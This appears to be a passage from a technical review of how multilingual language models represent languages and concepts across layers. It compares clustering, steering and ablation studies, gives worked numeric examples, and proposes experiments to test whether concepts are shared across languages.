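The two studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Martins and Dunn measured how often the closest centroid was the right one. This accuracy is already near 100% in the first layer, so it can barely rise when the clusters move further apart. The similarity of averages and the Fisher ratio can keep changing after classification is nearly perfect. A model's language can therefore be identifiable in every layer, even if the differences between languages are much larger in the later ones. Martins and Dunn saw greater separation at layer 16 than at layer 8, which fits this explanation.

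Pooling probably contributes too. *CLaS-Bench* computed its language vectors from latents at individual tokens, where a weak signal is harder to detect than in a sentence average. Bayazit and colleagues used windows of only five tokens and found that their cluster method mixed languages earlier in the model than decoding did. Even in highly multilingual models, the cluster method sometimes assigned a third language more probability than the language of the question.

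Text in a single language should also produce a rise in the late layers, because the latents near the end of the model have to specify the next word, which is in that language. The increase may therefore mostly reflect the output language, while the steadier signal in earlier layers reflects the input.

*CLaS-Bench* suggests that early layers encode language-agnostic features, but its measurements show only that languages differ less there. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found sparse autoencoder features specific to one language in the early layers of a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. They kept features that were active in every sample sentence of a language, then discarded those that were also consistently active on sequences of random tokens. At the layer they examined most closely, fewer than five features per language typically remained. Across the model, these features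 were most numerous in the earliest and latest layers, with moderate numbers in between, and the late ones were much more active.

### Readable language and used language

Classifiers achieve near-perfect accuracy in *CLaS-Bench*. The paper also tests how well their directions control the output language by adding various language directions to the latents while the model answers questions. The steering score runs from 0 to 100 and is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the intended language and the answers' relevance to the question, as judged by another model, so it is high only if both are high.

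| What the researchers changed | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Latents, by the difference between two languages' averages | 84.5 |
| Neurons active mainly in one language | 80.1 |
| Latents, along a classifier's direction | 48.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, by the difference between averages | 42.3 |
| Latents, along the direction from linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |
| Latents, along directions from principal component analysis | 15.1 |

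Asking for the language in the prompt scored about 67. The classifier directions scored 95.7 for English but only 9.0 for Greek, where the difference between averages scored 88.4.

Linear discriminant analysis shows how a direction can be excellent for reading and poor for control. It looks for the direction that best separates the target language from the others:

$$v = \Sigma_w^{-1}(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{other}})$$

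where the two $\mu$ are average latents and $\Sigma_w$ describes the scatter within each group. Suppose two languages differ by 4 in the first number of the latent, where the standard deviation is 4, and by 0.2 in the second number, where it is 0.05. If the two numbers vary independently, the formula divides each difference by the variance:

$$v = \left(\frac{4}{16}, \frac{0.2}{0.0025}\right) = (0.25,\ 80)$$

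This direction lies almost entirely along the second number, which alone classifies about 98% of latents correctly. If later layers set the output language based on the first number, pushing along $v$ will barely affect it. Pushing along the difference between the averages, (4, 0.2), changes mostly the first number.

The layer where languages are most separable isn't always the easiest to steer. When the steering direction was the difference between averages, a weak push in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was enough for a score above 80, although languages are least separable there. The later layers needed pushes up to five times as strong. A change in an early layer passes through more layers, which can amplify it. However, strong pushes in the early layers made the answers incoherent.

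Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, addressed the gap between reading and control by both adding and removing a language direction. The models were Qwen 3.5-2B, with 24 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model that Martins and Dunn studied. At each layer, Srivastav split the latents of translated sentences into 150 principal components and chose the one that best separated the two languages. To remove this axis $d$, he replaced the latent's position along it with the average:

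$$h' = h - \left((h - \mu) \cdot d\right) d$$

When the axis was added at layer 18 of Qwen, 99.4% of the characters in its replies to English prompts were Chinese, compared with only 2.7% for random directions of the same size. Steering therefore depends on the particular direction, not just on disturbing the model.

By contrast, when Srivastav removed the axis in an early or middle layer of Qwen, the model's replies to Chinese prompts still contained the usual 89% Chinese characters. Only removal at the last layer, layer 24, reduced the share, to 17.6%, with most of the text in English. In Llama, removal at the last layer reduced the share from 93.4% to 26%.

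The middle-layer axis may carry readable information about the language that the model doesn't use. Alternatively, the model may use the axis but also store the language in other directions, from which later layers can recover it. Srivastav favours the second explanation, partly because removing one axis did not fully suppress Spanish. Removing several language directions at once, over several layers, would help decide between the two explanations.

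The drop at layer 24 is weaker evidence about which layers determine the output language. Layer 24 is the last layer, and only the conversion to token scores follows it. Removing a direction shared by Chinese tokens there can therefore lower their scores directly, even if much earlier layers had already determined that the output would be Chinese.

The layers where steering works also depend on the language pair. In Qwen, steering from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, while English to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, so no single boundary for "the language decision" fits both pairs. Srivastav measured the language and repetitiveness of the replies but did not score their meaning. Some of the published examples are loosely related replies, so they are weak evidence that steering preserves content.

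Wong and colleagues found a clearer effect when they removed the two strongest features for a language at one layer and measured how well Llama 3.1 8B predicted text in several languages. Prediction became substantially worse only in that language, and mostly when the features were removed from later layers. English was again an exception, since removing its features had almost no effect in most layers. These results suggest that the model needs the language information that can be read from its late layers in order to predict text.

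### How separate the language directions are

If languages are directions in the latent space, changing one language should ideally leave the others alone. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tested this for eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. For each of the 28 pairs, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words. They then measured the overlap between the resulting directions with an adjusted inner product:

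$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^\top \Sigma_\gamma^{-1} \gamma'$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are two directions, and $\Sigma_\gamma$ is the covariance of all token vectors in the vocabulary. Adjusting for this covariance reduces the influence of directions in which token vectors vary a lot. An overlap near zero means the two directions are approximately separate.

Most pairs of directions with no language in common had little overlap. The remaining overlap tended to follow linguistic similarity. For example, a direction between Italian and Portuguese also helped distinguish French text from Spanish text. Some of the overlap came from spelling. Directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalizes all nouns.

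The separation is therefore incomplete, at least between languages. Near-zero overlap is also weaker evidence than it seems, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge this and give more weight to the pattern of exceptions.

Adding a language direction to a latent raised the scores of words in that language, as expected, but gave only limited control over longer text. Here too, the direction influences the model without determining its output. The study concerns the vectors used at the model's output, so it can't show how separate languages are in the middle layers. It also compares languages mainly with one another, and languages could overlap without making concepts language-specific.

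### Latents that cluster by language and share a concept

A small example shows why clustering leaves the question about concepts open. Suppose a latent is the sum of a concept part and a language part. The first two numbers encode the concept, with (1, 0) for BOOK and (0, 1) for LEMON. The third encodes the language, with 10 for Portuguese, 7 for Spanish and 0 for French:

| | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
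|---|---|---|---|
| BOOK | (1, 0, 10) | (1, 0, 7) | (1, 0, 0) |
| LEMON | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 7) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Centroid | (0.5, 0.5, 10) | (0.5, 0.5, 7) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The distance from Portuguese BOOK to the Portuguese centroid is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.7$, and the distance to the Spanish centroid is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.1$. All six latents lie closest to the centroid of their own language, so the clustering score is 100%. Portuguese BOOK is also closer to Portuguese LEMON (1.4) than to Spanish BOOK (3).

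But the concept part is identical in all three languages. A later layer that subtracts the second number from the first gets 1 for BOOK and −1 for LEMON in every language. Subtracting each language's centroid removes the language part, so BOOK becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0) in all three. *SHIFT* (2026) describes this correction as a baseline for multilingual search, along with a method that removes the strongest language directions.

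Now suppose the two concept codes are swapped in Spanish, as in the earlier example of a bound model, so that BOOK is (0, 1, 7) and LEMON is (1, 0, 7). The Spanish centroid stays at (0.5, 0.5, 7), and the clustering score is still 100%. But later layers now need information about the language to identify the concept. The clustering score therefore can't distinguish this model from the first, in which the languages share concept codes.

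### What would count against a shared concept

Moving a latent from one language to another would distinguish the two models. The Spanish centroid minus the Portuguese centroid is (0, 0, −3) in both. Adding this difference to Portuguese BOOK gives (1, 0, 7), which is Spanish BOOK in the first model and Spanish LEMON in the second. A researcher could make this change at the concept-word position in a middle layer and have the model translate the word into French. If the answer often changed to another concept, or became random while ordinary translation still worked, that would be strong evidence against a shared concept. Adding a random vector of the same length would be a control.

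The steering results in *CLaS-Bench* come close to this test. Adding the difference between averages changed the language of the answers, which generally stayed relevant. If each language used its own codes for concepts, this shift should often have changed what the answers were about as well. But the relevance score has only three levels and applies to whole answers, so it would miss many small errors. The model also still had access to the original question while generating its answer, which may have helped keep the answer relevant.

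Another test would be to erase information about the input language at the concept-word position and check whether the model still translates the word. A researcher could do this with LEACE, which *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* uses to transform latents so that a linear classifier can no longer separate the languages. If translation failed after this erasure but still worked after erasing an unrelated property, that would suggest later layers need the input language to interpret the concept. If translation still worked after the language was erased, the result would be harder to interpret, because LEACE can leave behind information that a more complex classifier could recover.

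A researcher could gather further evidence by training a classifier to distinguish BOOK from LEMON in Portuguese latents, then testing it on French latents after subtracting the centroids. If it did no better than chance, the two languages could not be using the same directions for these concepts. Better accuracy would show only that the shared code is readable.

Finding the same concept in the same layers is not enough either. Schut and colleagues corrupted prompts about cities and restored parts of the computation to see where the model processes facts. The important layers were similar across languages, but both models in the example above could produce that result.

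The strongest evidence against language-agnostic concepts would be a failure to transfer, for example if latents for BOOK from Portuguese, Russian and Estonian prompts did not help a model write the word in a fourth language. In Körner and colleagues' experiments on EuroLLM, such transfer generally worked but failed for some rare concepts. A fair comparison for those failures would use a donor prompt in the same language as the recipient prompt. If that also failed, the model might not have learned the word well, but if it worked where donors in other languages had failed, the concept would be tied to its language.
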